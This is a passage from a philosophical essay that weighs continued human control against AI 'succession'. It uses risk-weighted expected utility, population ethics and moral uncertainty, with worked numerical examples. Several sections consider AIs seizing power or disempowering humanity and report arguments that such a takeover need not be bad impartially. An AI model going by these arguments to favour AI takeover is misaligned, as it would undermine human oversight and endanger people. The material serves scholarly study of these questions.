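Mogensen argues that the inference fails because of a problem John Broome found in the idea that extra happy lives are neutral. If a world has one person at welfare level 5, adding a second person at level 5 is supposed to be neutral, and so is adding that person at level 6 instead. If neutral meant "exactly as good", the two larger worlds would be equally good, yet the second is better for one person and worse for nobody. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore have to say that a larger world is neither better than the original, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

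Neutrality of this kind can cancel losses. Two people at level 4 are better than one at 5 and one at 1, since the total is higher and equally shared. That second world is not worse than a world with one person at 5, because it only adds a life worth living. So two people at 4 are not worse than one at 5, even though the first person is worse off and the only other change, adding a person, is neutral. A few miserable lives among many good ones therefore need not make a future worse than an empty world. But neutrality can cancel gains in the same way, so defenders of the asymmetry also struggle to show that a happy future would be better than an empty one, even if humanity has final value.

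REU's formula only works if every future is better than, worse than or exactly as good as every other. On this view, an empty world and a happy one are none of these. Treating them as tied makes the calculation possible, but Broome's argument shows that they are not equal.

David Benatar ranks the empty world strictly best. He argues that the absence of pain is good even when nobody exists to benefit, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life.

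Mogensen tests this with two short lives. The first has a mild pleasure of 1 in each of two periods and no pain, and Benatar accepts that this life is no worse than never existing. The second has a pleasure of 5 followed by a pain of 1. It seems better than the first, so it cannot be worse than never existing either. To reject this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that it is ever worth enduring pain for greater happiness.

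Negative utilitarians, who count only suffering, also rank an empty world above any future that contains suffering. R. N. Smart's well-known objection is that they would have to welcome a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen points out that the objection needs a correction, because their view favors human extinction only as part of the end of every being that can suffer. They need not welcome a human extinction that left suffering animals or AIs behind.

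### Two ways of making the empty world worst

We can also remove the suffering-filled future from the base case and add its probability to that of the empty world. Human control then has an 11% chance of an empty world, a 79% chance of a modest future and a 10% chance of a flourishing one. For succession, the chances are 30%, 20% and 50%. The values of the three outcomes stay at 0, 10 and 100. The empty world is now the worst outcome, but only because we removed the suffering-filled future that ranked below it.

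Only the two upper steps remain, and succession still leads by 34.1 in expected utility and by 18.6 at k = 2. Human control catches up only at an exponent of about 4.5, compared with 2.7 in the base case. Without the worst future, human control loses its largest advantage, which is its smaller chance of astronomical suffering.

The result is very different if the empty world is ranked below the suffering-filled one. Someone might value the existence of intelligent beings so highly that they prefer even a future full of misery to nothing. For example, suppose the empty world has a value of −100 and the suffering-filled future has a value of −50, with the original probabilities unchanged.

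| Step | Size | G_C | G_S | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty to suffering-filled | 50 | 0.90 | 0.75 | −7.5 | −12.4 |
| Suffering-filled to modest | 60 | 0.89 | 0.70 | −11.4 | −18.1 |
| Modest to flourishing | 90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +36.0 | +21.6 |
| Total | | | | +17.1 | −8.9 |

Succession still has the higher expected utility, but it loses at k = 2, and the break-even exponent falls to about 1.6. The main reason is that succession is 15 percentage points more likely to leave the world empty. That difference mattered little in the base case because the step from empty to modest was small. Now an empty world is 110 units below a modest future, and risk-avoidance gives the lower steps extra weight. The smaller penalty for suffering does not explain the result, because the break-even exponent would be slightly lower still, at about 1.5, if the suffering-filled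 future also had a value of −100.

| Version | Empty | Suffering-filled | Break-even exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0 | −100 | 2.7 |
| Suffering-filled future left out | 0 | none | 4.5 |
| Empty world ranked worst | −100 | −50 | 1.6 |

Two people who both rank the empty world worst can therefore move in opposite directions from the base case. One leaves out astronomical suffering, which favors succession, while the other thinks emptiness is terrible, which counts against it. If we start from the first view and gradually lower the value of the empty world, control ranks first at k = 2 once that value is below about −60. Under expected utility, the value has to fall below about −180.

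All this assumes that succession is more likely than continued human control to lead to an empty world. For someone who expects humans to destroy themselves if they stay in charge, and AIs to be more careful, giving the empty world a low value favors succession.

### When emptiness ranks first

Suppose, as a simplified version of the asymmetry, that the empty, modest and flourishing futures all have a value of 0 and the suffering-filled one stays at −100. This leaves only one step in value, from −100 to 0. Human control has a 99% chance of avoiding astronomical suffering and succession has a 95% chance, so control is better at every exponent. Attitudes to risk don't change this result, because succession no longer offers a gain to offset its larger risk.

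Pro-extinctionists would go further and give both the modest and the flourishing futures a negative value, say −30. The empty world is then the best outcome, and succession is more likely to produce it. In expected utility, the step up from the suffering-filled future favors control by 2.8 and the step up to emptiness favors succession by 4.5. Succession wins by 1.7 because it makes emptiness more likely, a reason few of its supporters would welcome. The break-even exponent is about 1.3. At k = 2 control is ahead by 3.9, since a risk-avoidant pro-extinctionist gives less weight to the chance of emptiness and more to the danger of suffering.

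Giving the modest and flourishing futures the same value suits someone who thinks all inhabited worlds are about equally regrettable. A negative utilitarian who added up suffering would probably rank the flourishing future lower than the modest one, because even rare suffering adds up to a lot in a vast population. If the modest future were valued at −3 and the flourishing one stayed at −30, control would win by about 14 in expected utility and would stay ahead at every higher exponent. The 50% chance of flourishing, succession's main attraction in the base case, would then be one of the main reasons to oppose it.

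### Human extinction without an empty world

Human extinction would not necessarily leave the world empty. An engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare most other animals. Mogensen notes that wild animals could go on living and suffering for another one to two billion years, until the brightening Sun boils the seas away. If AI caused the extinction, the AIs would remain.

Some opponents of delaying AI development stress this point. An asteroid that wiped out complex life would end civilization and everything it might have achieved, whereas AIs that killed or disempowered humanity could continue civilization, spread through the universe and perhaps live well. The deaths of everyone alive would still be a disaster for those people. But these opponents argue that someone who cares impartially about welfare over the very long run has no reason to equate the takeover with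 the asteroid, and that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species.

Greaves accepts part of this. She thinks humans are special among the species now on Earth because of their intelligence and their high capacity for well-being. Replacement by AIs with both qualities need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even AIs that felt nothing could prevent a catastrophe by creating large numbers of other beings with good lives.

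Agreement that humanity must survive can therefore hide a disagreement about succession. Nick Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include AI successors. Finneron-Burns observes that if humanity means having abilities such as reasoning and making art, it could continue without any humans. It could also end while humans lived on, for example if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason.

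Critics reply that the argument shows only that an AI civilization could be valuable. AIs may not care about the things that make human lives go well, and it is uncertain whether they would have moral value at all. Defenders answer that an AI civilization could turn out better than a human one as easily as worse. Equal chances of being better or worse by the same amount cancel out in expected utility, but REU with a convex risk function gives the bad possibilities more weight than the good ones. A risk-avoidant person can therefore prefer a human civilization to an AI civilization of the same expected value without any bias toward the human species.

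Some critics accept that they value human civilization for its own sake. This position is coherent, and a wish to conserve what already exists is a reason to hold it. Mogensen suggests that someone with that wish would naturally exclude radically alien descendants from the humanity worth preserving. He also describes a less restrictive test, under which successors count if their values grew out of ours through changes we could endorse. AIs that revised their values through good arguments might pass this test, but AIs that seized power in pursuit of some arbitrary goal would not.

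The difference between extinction and emptiness also weakens Pettigrew's case for extinction as the cautious choice. He considers the objection that his model leaves out animals and AIs, and replies that including them would mostly add more minds to the long happy and long miserable futures. Mogensen answers that including them would also make extinction itself risky. If misaligned AI caused the extinction, power would pass to agents whose values are harder to predict than human ones, and survival might then seem safer.

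In Pettigrew's model, survival carries about a 1-in-10-million chance of the long miserable future, and extinction carries none. If AIs left in charge after human extinction had even a slightly greater chance than that of creating equally vast suffering, extinction would make the worst outcome more likely. Survival would then be preferable at every exponent, unless the AIs were also more likely than humans to reach one of the better futures.

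The chance of human extinction should not be used as the chance of an empty world, because AIs may live on after humans die out. Suppose succession is assigned a 25% chance of leading to an empty world, but 10 of those percentage points really belong to worlds where humans have died out and AIs live modestly good lives. If the empty world is ranked worst, with a value of −100, moving those points to the modest future raises the break-even exponent from about 1.6 to 2.5. In the base case, where the empty world has a value of 0, the same correction raises it only from about 2.7 to 2.8.

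## Where zero sits, and whether a modest future beats an empty world

The base case gives the empty world a value of 0 and the modest future a value of 10. REU depends on the gaps between futures, so changing which future gets the zero makes no difference as long as the gaps stay the same. People disagree about how good a life has to be before it improves the world, and different answers do change the gaps. Some other rules also treat gains and losses differently, and for them the starting point matters a great deal.

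### Moving every value together

Suppose we multiply every future's value by a positive number a and then add a constant b. The REU of either option becomes

(a × v₁ + b) + r(G₂) × a × (v₂ − v₁) + … + r(Gₙ) × a × (vₙ − vₙ₋₁)

= a × REU + b.

Adding the same amount to the value of every future raises both options equally, so the one that was ahead stays ahead. In the base case at k = 2, adding 100 takes human control from 6.8 to 106.8 and succession from 17.7 to 117.7, so succession still leads by 10.8. Multiplying every value by ten makes the lead ten times as large but doesn't change the order.

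For the same reason, a negative REU does not show that an option is bad. If we subtracted 20 from every value in the base case, both options would score below zero at k = 2, and succession would still be ahead by 10.8.

Pettigrew relies on this when he considers adding animals and AIs to his model. If adding them multiplied the value of every future by the same factor, his ranking of the charities would not change. The ranking would also stay the same if he subtracted 10^4, the value he gives to extinction, from the value of each of the four futures, so that extinction became the zero point.

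### The neutral level

Raising the standard that a life must meet to improve the world lowers the value of inhabited futures but not the value of the empty one.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, begin with a life that is neutral for the person living it, meaning that it is as good as a life without any experiences. They give such a life a well-being of 0. They then define a critical level, the well-being at which adding a person, with everyone else unaffected, leaves the world exactly as good as before. This is the neutral level. If it is a fixed number c, and the people who ever live have lifetime well-being u₁ to uₙ, the value of a world is

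(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c) = total well-being − c × n.

The total view sets the critical level, c, at 0, so any life worth living improves the world. Critical-level views set it higher. John Broome also puts his "neutral level for existence" above the level at which a life is neutral for the person, as Bykvist (2007) explains. On these views, a life between 0 and c is good for the person who has it but makes the world slightly worse. Mediocre lives are the most likely to fall in this gap, so the choice of c can decide whether a modest future is better than an empty one.

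The main reason for a positive neutral level is to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues prove that it follows from several modest-looking assumptions. With illustrative numbers, the proof goes like this:

1. Ten billion people have a well-being of 100. Add a trillion people with a well-being of 1. If every life worth living improves the world, this is an improvement.
2. Share the same total equally, which gives everyone about 1.98. If equality is at least as good as inequality when the total is the same, the world is no worse.
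3. Raise everyone to 2, which is clearly better.

So about a trillion people at 2 are better than ten billion at 100, and using smaller numbers than 1 and 2 would bring the larger population's level as close to 0 as we like. Blackorby and colleagues reject the assumption in step 1. They argue that people who never exist have no interests, so it makes no sense to say they would gain from being created.

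A positive neutral level doesn't imply that people with mediocre lives would be better dead. Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which the neutral level is 2 and two people have lifetime well-being of 4 and 1. The world's value is (4 − 2) + (1 − 2) = 1. Killing the second person early enough to reduce their lifetime well-being to 0 would lower the value to (4 − 2) + (0 − 2) = 0, because someone who has lived still counts. If that person had never existed, the value would have been 2. Someone who ranks a modest future below an empty one can therefore oppose creating the modest future without approving of any deaths.

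Critical-level views have an awkward implication of their own, which philosophers call the sadistic conclusion. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) gives an example with a neutral level of 30. A world with one person at −30 has a value of −60, while a world with four people at 10 has a value of −80. The world with one miserable person therefore ranks above the world with four people whose lives are worth living. Every positive fixed neutral level leads to this conclusion.

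Views that avoid both conclusions have another drawback. Blackorby and colleagues describe one such family of views, which switches between critical-level, average and total utilitarianism depending on how well off people are on average. They test it on a parent who can either help a disabled child or have a second child. On these views, the better choice can depend on how happy Euclid was, although the parent cannot affect him. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, given some basic conditions and a neutral level that is never negative, any view that avoids both conclusions must take into account the well-being of such unaffected people.

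On total and critical-level views, the people who have already lived add the same total to the value of every future, so they don't affect the comparison between human control and succession. On an average view they would, and the choice could depend, for example, on how well people lived in ancient Greece.

### A modest future worth less than nothing

If the modest future in the base case is worth −10 instead of 10, and nothing else changes, it ranks between the suffering-filled future and the empty world. Human control then has a 20% chance of leading to an empty world or better, compared with 75% for succession.

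| Step | Size | G_C | G_S | Difference at k = 1 | Difference at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering-filled to modest | 90 | 0.99 | 0.95 | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Modest to empty | 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 | +5.5 | +5.2 |
| Empty to flourishing | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | +40.0 | +24.0 |
| Total | | | | +41.9 | +22.2 |

Succession's lead at k = 2 roughly doubles, from 10.8 to 22.2, and the break-even exponent rises from about 2.7 to 3.6. Most of the change comes from the middle step. In the base case, the empty world ranked slightly below the modest future, so human control benefited from its 79% chance of a modest future. That chance no longer helps control at this step, because the modest future is now the second-worst result, and succession gains partly because it is more likely to leave the world empty.

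The break-even exponent changes smoothly as the modest and empty futures swap ranks. It is about 3.1 when the two are equally good.

| Value of the modest future | Break-even exponent |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 |
| 10 (base case) | 2.7 |
| 0 | 3.1 |
| −10 | 3.6 |
| −50 | 6.0 |

How good the modest future is matters even to people who agree that it is better than an empty world. Someone who considers an ordinary human future half as good as the best one needs to be only mildly risk-avoidant to prefer human control.

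Holding the other values fixed is a simplification, since a higher neutral level lowers the value of every inhabited future. For example, suppose the three inhabited futures have equal populations and the higher level lowers each value by 20. The suffering-filled future falls to −120, the modest one to −10 and the flourishing one to 80. The break-even exponent is then about 3.1, so the shift towards succession is about half as large. By the invariance of REU, this is the same as raising the empty world from 0 to 20 and leaving the values of the inhabited futures unchanged.

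A modest future with a large enough population could rank below the suffering-filled one, which would be the sadistic conclusion. Succession would then be better at every exponent, because it would have an 80% chance of avoiding the worst future, compared with 21% under human control, and a higher chance of an outcome at least as good as each of the others.

The neutral level also affects what counts as flourishing. Bentham's Bulldog points out that the best world on the total view might be bad on a critical-level view if it is full of lives below the critical level. Conversely, the best world on a critical-level view might have only about 1% of the value possible on the total view. He uses this to argue for AIs that can work out which view is right. But succession also carries a risk, because AIs that settled on the wrong view could act on it very efficiently.

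Suppose AIs are as successful as the base case assumes, but their idea of success is a huge population of barely happy minds. A critical-level theorist who valued that future at only −10 would move succession's 50% chance of flourishing to the modest future. Human control would then lead by 13.1 in expected utility, and it would also lead at every higher exponent. A larger population would make the result worse.

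Nobody has established where the neutral level is. Broome (2000) argues in *Cost-benefit analysis and population* that there can be only one, but that it might be very vague. If it is, adding a person whose well-being falls within a wide range would be neither definitely good nor definitely bad. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga study views that replace the single level with a set of levels and allow that some worlds cannot be ranked. They show that, under some plausible conditions, the set must be an unbroken interval.

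REU needs a complete ranking, so a vague neutral level requires a separate calculation for each level in the range. Suppose the modest future could have any value from −10 to 10, while the values of the other futures stay fixed. Succession ranks higher across this whole range if the exponent is below about 2.7, and human control does if it is above about 3.6. Between those exponents, the verdict is vague because it depends on which neutral level is used.

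### Gains and losses from a reference point

Psychologists have found that people's choices are not invariant in the way that REU comparisons are. In Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), 25 graduate students compared two gambles, each with an even chance of a loss or a gain. The first had a loss of $20 and a gain of $50, and the second had a loss of $50 and a gain that the students set. The median gain that made the two gambles equally attractive was $112, so an extra $30 of possible loss required an extra $62 of possible gain.

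Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to all the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything. If people cared only about the gaps between results, the answer should also have risen by $70, to $182. The median answer was $149, so $29 was now enough to make up for the $30 difference. Tversky and Kahneman conclude that a standard rank-dependent model, which has no reference point, cannot explain so large an effect.

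Cumulative prospect theory measures every result as a gain or loss from a reference point. For a typical participant, a gain of x was worth x^0.88 and a loss of x was worth −2.25 × x^0.88. The exponent makes each further dollar matter a little less, and the multiplier makes losses count more than twice as much as equal gains.

The theory also weights results by rank, but separately on each side of the reference point. The weight of a gain depends on the probability of doing at least that well, and the weight of a loss on the probability of doing at least that badly. People give too much weight to small chances of very good and very bad results, so the weighting functions are not simple powers of the probability.

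We can isolate the effect of the reference point by leaving the base case's probabilities unweighted, treating value as proportional to the size of the gain or loss, and multiplying all losses by the same number. If the empty world is the reference point, only the suffering-filled future is a loss, and human control comes out ahead once losses count more than about 8.5 times as much as gains. If the modest future is the reference point, the empty world is a loss too, and a multiplier above about 6.1 is enough. If the flourishing future is the reference point, every other future is a loss, so the multiplier doesn't change the ranking and succession stays ahead.

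A multiplier of 2.25 is too small to favor control in any of these cases. Cumulative prospect theory is also meant to describe how people choose, mostly about money, and not to advise them. Someone who feels that losing human self-government would be worse than gaining it would be good may be reporting loss aversion of this kind, but that doesn't settle whether loss aversion should count in a moral decision.

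### Ranking the difference that an act makes

A related rule, difference-making REU, uses Buchak's formula but ranks the changes an act might cause, compared with doing nothing, rather than whole worlds. Its zero is therefore the status quo. Laura Duffy used both versions of REU to compare charitable projects in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023).

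The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000 spent. A score of 5 means 100,000 units of good, and −5 means 100,000 units of harm. The units can differ between columns, so the signs are easier to compare across a row than the sizes. Both existential-risk projects try to prevent catastrophes, such as human extinction, that would destroy the value of the future. Their effects last between 10,000 and 100,000 years. The risky project has a larger expected effect but is less likely to have any effect, and it is less clear whether that effect would be good.

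| Project | Expected value | REU | Difference-making REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project | 5.0 | 4.3 | −5.3 |
| Conservative existential-risk project | 4.6 | 3.9 | −3.8 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The risky project drops from best on the list to worst, and becomes much worse than doing nothing. This result doesn't require an extreme attitude to risk. Expected value favors a gamble that might save 1,000 people over saving ten for certain once the gamble's chance of success exceeds 1%. According to Rethink Priorities, someone who insisted on at least a 3% chance before taking that gamble would reject all the existential-risk projects under the difference-making rule. With a risk function of the form p^k, that person's k would be about 1.3.

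A simplified case shows why the sign changes. Suppose a project has a small chance a of preventing a catastrophe and an even smaller chance b of causing one, and that the catastrophe would destroy L units of value. REU is applied to the world as a whole, and the project lowers the world's probability of catastrophe by a − b, which is an improvement at any level of risk avoidance.

The difference-making rule instead ranks three results of the project: causing a loss of L, changing nothing and preventing a loss of L. The score is

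L × [r(a) − (1 − r(1 − b))],

which is roughly L × (a^k − k × b) when both chances are small. Let k = 1.5, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing it. Then a^k is 1 in a million and k × b is 1.5 in a million, so the score is negative even though the project is 100 times as likely to help as to harm. The hen and malaria projects avoid this problem because they are likely to do at least some good.

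Two other features of Duffy's model affect these results. The bad states in its REU calculation include an existential catastrophe and the suffering of hens and shrimp, but no future of astronomical suffering. Preventing extinction therefore insures against a bad state in this model, whereas in Pettigrew's it makes the worst future more likely. With strong ambiguity aversion added to ordinary REU, the risky project scores −4.2, so uncertainty about the odds can make the score negative even without a status-quo zero.

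### Succession measured from the status quo

To apply the difference-making rule to succession, we have to specify which arrangement counts as doing nothing. If it is human control, then keeping control makes no difference and scores 0. The score for succession depends on how its results compare with what would have happened under human control, and the base case doesn't specify how the two are connected.

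The simplest assumption is that the futures under succession and human control are independent. Succession then has a 47% chance of producing a better future than human control would, a 23% chance of an equally good one and a 29% chance of a worse one. The lowest-ranked case, with a probability of 0.5%, is now one in which AIs fill the universe with suffering when humans would have made it flourish, a difference of −200. At k = 2, succession scores −3.8 and loses to human control. The break-even exponent falls from about 2.7 to about 1.9.

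If succession counts as doing nothing, succession wins under the same rule. Keeping humans in charge becomes the risky intervention, since it would probably give up a better future, and it scores −64 at k = 2. So whichever arrangement is the default wins, even though the probabilities and values are the same.

The connection between the two sets of results matters as well. Suppose that the same luck would decide how well either arrangement turned out, so that succession's worst 5% of cases line up with control's worst 5%, and so on up the ranking. With human control as the default, succession then has a 4% chance of making a difference of −100, a 19% chance of −10, a 37% chance of no difference and a 40% chance of +90. At k = 2 its score is

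−100 + 0.96^2 × 90 + 0.77^2 × 10 + 0.40^2 × 90 = 3.3,

so it beats human control after all. Ordinary REU gives the same answer either way, because it uses only the probabilities of each option's own results.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this sensitivity shows a conflict between difference-making and benevolence, the wish for the world to be better. In one of their examples, a fair coin decides how good the world will be.

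| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x |

If x is a small positive number, B is the better gamble for the world. Each act has a 50% chance of a world worth 10, but B's other possible world is slightly better than A's. Compared with doing nothing, however, A is certain to add 10, while B adds either 0 or 20 + x. With r(p) = p^2, the difference-making rule gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 5 + x/4, so A scores higher for any x below 20.

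Groups can do worse still when each member is risk-averse about their own contribution. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors who can each either save two lives for certain while causing a small harm, or take a gamble that saves four lives or none. The gambles are linked so that exactly one succeeds. If both donors gamble, they are certain to save four lives and cause no harm. Risk-averse donors may instead both choose the safe option, which saves four lives in total but causes the harm twice.

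Greaves and colleagues leave open that it is sometimes acceptable to care about the difference one makes. Morality may include more than benevolence, and someone might think that causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. That would be a reason to measure succession from the status quo, but only if the status quo is clearly defined. Greaves and colleagues accept the idea of "doing nothing" for the sake of argument, but note that it may not be coherent enough to matter morally.

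The default is especially hard to define here. Bentham's Bulldog expects that a handoff might happen gradually, much as each generation takes over from the last, with AIs making more and more of the important decisions because they are better at it. If society is heading that way, succession would be the default, and keeping humans in charge would take deliberate effort. Bentham's Bulldog also expects some separate decisions along the way, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. In that decision, doing nothing would leave humans in charge of the law. The difference-making rule could therefore favor succession when applied to the whole process and human control when applied to a single step.

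## How to rank an AI-populated world of uncertain value

A world of AIs has no fixed place in the ranking, because its value depends on what the AIs experience, if anything. Someone unsure about this can either give the world a single value, averaged over the possibilities, or list each possibility as a separate future. The choice makes no difference to expected utility, but it changes REU and can reverse the verdict.

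### One average or several futures

Consider a simpler comparison than the base case, again with invented numbers. Human control leads to a modest future, worth 10, for certain. Succession leads to a world of AIs that has a 50% chance of flourishing (100), a 30% chance of containing no experience (0) and a 20% chance of being filled with suffering (−100). Its average value is

0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 30.

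If we enter the AI world as one outcome worth 30, succession has no risk left in it. It scores 30 at every exponent and always beats human control. If we enter the three possibilities separately, the score is

−100 + 0.8^k × 100 + 0.5^k × 100.

This also equals 30 when k = 1, but it falls as k rises. Succession loses once k passes about 1.43, and at k = 2 it scores −100 + 64 + 25 = −11.

*Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) explains why this happens. Grouping outcomes changes how bad the worst one is and how likely it is, and REU is sensitive to both. In the paper's example, a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 scores 5/9 at k = 2. If we merge the two lower outcomes and value the result at 1/4, which is what REU itself assigns to an even chance of 0 or 1, the gamble scores only 4/9. Valuing the merged outcome at the ordinary average of 1/2 gives 2/3, which is too high, so the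 problem does not come from using the wrong kind of average.

We can also divide the AI world only partly, by asking whether the AIs are conscious or whether they suffer.

| Futures listed under succession | REU at k = 2 | Break-even exponent |
|---|---|---|
| One AI world (30) | 30 | none |
| Conscious AIs (42.9, 70%); no experience (0, 30%) | 21 | 4.1 |
| No suffering (62.5, 80%); suffering (−100, 20%) | 4 | 1.75 |
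| All three possibilities | −11 | 1.43 |

Merging the flourishing and suffering worlds favors succession most, because averaging the value of conscious AIs' lives offsets the worst possibility with the best. A person who asks only whether AIs will be conscious could therefore accept succession at an exponent of 3 or 4, while someone with the same beliefs who also asks how the AIs' lives will go would reject it.

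The base case already divides succession into four futures. If we replaced them with their average, succession would be worth 47 with certainty. Human control is worth 16.9 in expected utility and less as k rises, so no risk-avoidant person could prefer it.

### How far to divide

Buchak answers that REU applies only to final outcomes, described fully enough that no further fact would change their value to the person choosing. On this view, giving the AI world a value of 30 is a mistake, because its value depends on whether its inhabitants are in bliss or agony. Those possibilities have to appear as separate outcomes.

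Thoma and Weisberg argue that this answer causes a problem for REU elsewhere. In the Allais paradox, the certain $1 million is attractive because it looks safe, but a person who wins it may still fall ill or lose the money. They model the rest of life as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where $1 million adds 1. With an exponent of k = 2, the million then scores 0.887 and the gamble scores 0.900, so REU no longer produces the preference it was meant to explain. They found no exponent that restores the usual pair of preferences at that standard deviation. Exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 restore them if the standard deviation is 0.1, but Thoma and Weisberg consider so little uncertainty about a whole life implausible.

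Like the safe million, the modest future under human control is not really guaranteed. If human control has a 10% chance of leading to a suffering-filled future and a 10% chance of leading to a flourishing one, its expected utility falls only from 10 to 8. At k = 2, however, its REU falls from 10 to −10, almost level with succession's −11. The break-even exponent rises from 1.43 to about 1.95. Dividing succession into its possible outcomes while treating human control as a single outcome therefore makes control look safer than it is.

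One reply is that people may decide for themselves where to stop dividing. Thoma and Weisberg quote the philosopher Edward McClennen, who held that an agent must set a horizon and treat whatever lies beyond it as irrelevant. They object that this makes the verdict depend on how someone frames the choice, and that details a person ignores in one decision often matter to them in another. Someone who cares about AI suffering when deciding how to treat AIs can hardly ignore it when deciding whether to put them in charge.

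If a full description is impossible, Thoma and Weisberg think expected utility may be the better shortcut even for someone who accepts REU. Buchak herself notes that, on some plausible assumptions, the two rules recommend much the same choices once the outcomes are described in full. That agreement may not hold here, because the AI world in the example has only three possible values, very far apart, and a fuller description need not fill the gaps between them.

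### Facts about AI minds and questions about their value

More facts could settle some of the uncertainty about an AI world, but some would remain even if we knew every fact. Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, illustrates the difference with two people. A driver who runs red lights knows that human lives matter but not whether anyone will be hurt, while a hesitant meat-eater knows that dinner requires killing a cow but not how much the cow matters.

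Uncertainty about whether an AI feels anything looks like the driver's, while uncertainty about whether an unfeeling AI could still have a valuable existence is closer to the meat-eater's. On some views of well-being, knowledge, virtue, friendship and the satisfaction of desires are good in themselves, with or without experience. So people who agreed on every fact about a civilization of unfeeling AIs could still disagree about whether it was worth having.

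The boundary is not always clear. Some philosophers think mental states consist entirely of information processing and the behavior it supports, while others think a system could do all the same processing and feel nothing. Two researchers could therefore agree on everything about how an AI works and still disagree about whether it suffers.

Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, show why the classification matters. They imagine someone with equal confidence in two risk-averse moral views. Each view values an even chance of 4 or 0 at only 1, although the average is 2. The person has two options. The first has a known result, worth 4 on one view and 0 on the other. The second has two equally likely results, and both views agree that one is worth 4 and the other 0. Dietrich and Jabarian identify four ways of taking an expected value.

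| Treatment of risk | Known result, disputed value | Unknown result, agreed value |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize factual risk only | 2 | 1 |
| Penalize moral risk only | 1 | 2 |
| Penalize both | 1 | 1 |
| Penalize neither | 2 | 2 |

Most work on moral uncertainty uses the method in the first row. It evaluates the whole gamble under each moral view and then averages the results, so risk aversion affects only uncertainty about the facts. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all such methods agree only for someone certain that a gamble should be valued by its expected value. Anyone who gives some credence to REU with a k above 1 has to choose among them.

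The AI world can be split in the same way. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AIs suffer terribly and an 80% chance that they feel nothing but produce magnificent science and art. Suppose also that someone is 62.5% confident in a moral view on which those achievements are worth 100, and 37.5% confident in one on which they are worth nothing. The overall chances of 100, 0 and −100 are still 50%, 30% and 20%.

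At k = 2, succession scores 28 if unfelt achievement has value and −36 if only experience does. The usual method averages these to get 4, while penalizing both kinds of risk gives −11, as before. Human control scores 10, so it wins under both methods. But for exponents between about 1.43 and 1.75, the verdict depends on whether risk aversion extends to moral uncertainty.

### Should risk aversion apply to moral uncertainty?

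The case for extending caution to moral risk is that caution should apply to more than factual risk. If someone is sure that a cautious attitude to risk is correct, a method that ignores moral risk conflicts with that conviction. Dietrich and Jabarian raised this objection in a 2018 version of their paper, and gave a conditional defense of a method that treats both kinds of risk alike. There is also a practical reason to treat them alike, which is that factual and moral questions about consciousness are hard to separate. If the two kinds of risk were treated differently, the choice between human control and succession could depend on whether a question about AI minds was classed as factual or moral.

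A related argument is already common in debates about robots and other unfamiliar minds. Danaher, in *Moral uncertainty and our relationships with unknown minds*, calls it the "risk asymmetry argument" because it appeals to a difference between the risks of accepting a moral claim and the risks of rejecting it. In everyday dealings with an AI, wrongly denying that it matters might be the worse mistake, which would favor treating it well. In succession, wrongly assuming that AIs matter could mean giving the future to beings whose existence had no value. A cautious person can therefore have reason both to treat AIs kindly and to be reluctant to let them replace us.

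Weatherson rejects hedging against moral error altogether. A cook who thinks an unmarked bottle probably holds sweetener, but possibly arsenic, should leave its contents out of the cake. Many people think that someone who believes eating meat is probably permissible, but possibly wrong, should be equally careful and order tofu, but Weatherson holds that if eating meat is in fact permissible, a small chance that it is wrong gives no reason to avoid it.

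Part of the argument is about the consistency of the principle that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is certainly permissible. Someone who is sure of this principle, sure that eating vegetables is permissible and almost sure that eating meat is permissible would have to conclude that eating meat is certainly wrong, which contradicts their own uncertainty about it. Weatherson also objects that moral hedging is motivated by a concern to avoid wrongdoing as such, rather than by concern for the people or animals affected. Other philosophers reply that caring about morality in this way can be a decent response to uncertainty.

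Two further critics reach similar conclusions. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, argues that a person should do what is actually required, even if they suspect that it is deeply wrong, because otherwise holding a false moral view would excuse bad behavior. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, argues that the reasons for wanting a theory of choice under factual uncertainty do not apply to moral uncertainty. Some facts are impossible to find out, and honest ignorance of them is an excuse, whereas moral truths can in principle be known.

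On these views, the right score for succession in the mixed example is 28 if unfelt achievement has that value and −36 if it does not, rather than −11 or 4. People who hold the wrong view of unfelt achievement get the wrong answer. This may accurately describe what people ought to do, but it offers little help to someone who doesn't know which view is true.

Succession also differs from the critics' examples in that even a committed moral hedger has no safe option. Eating vegetables is morally safe, but humans who stay in control might neglect or torment digital minds. Weatherson makes the same point about public policy, where a ban on eating meat would itself risk a serious wrong by interfering with people's freedom.

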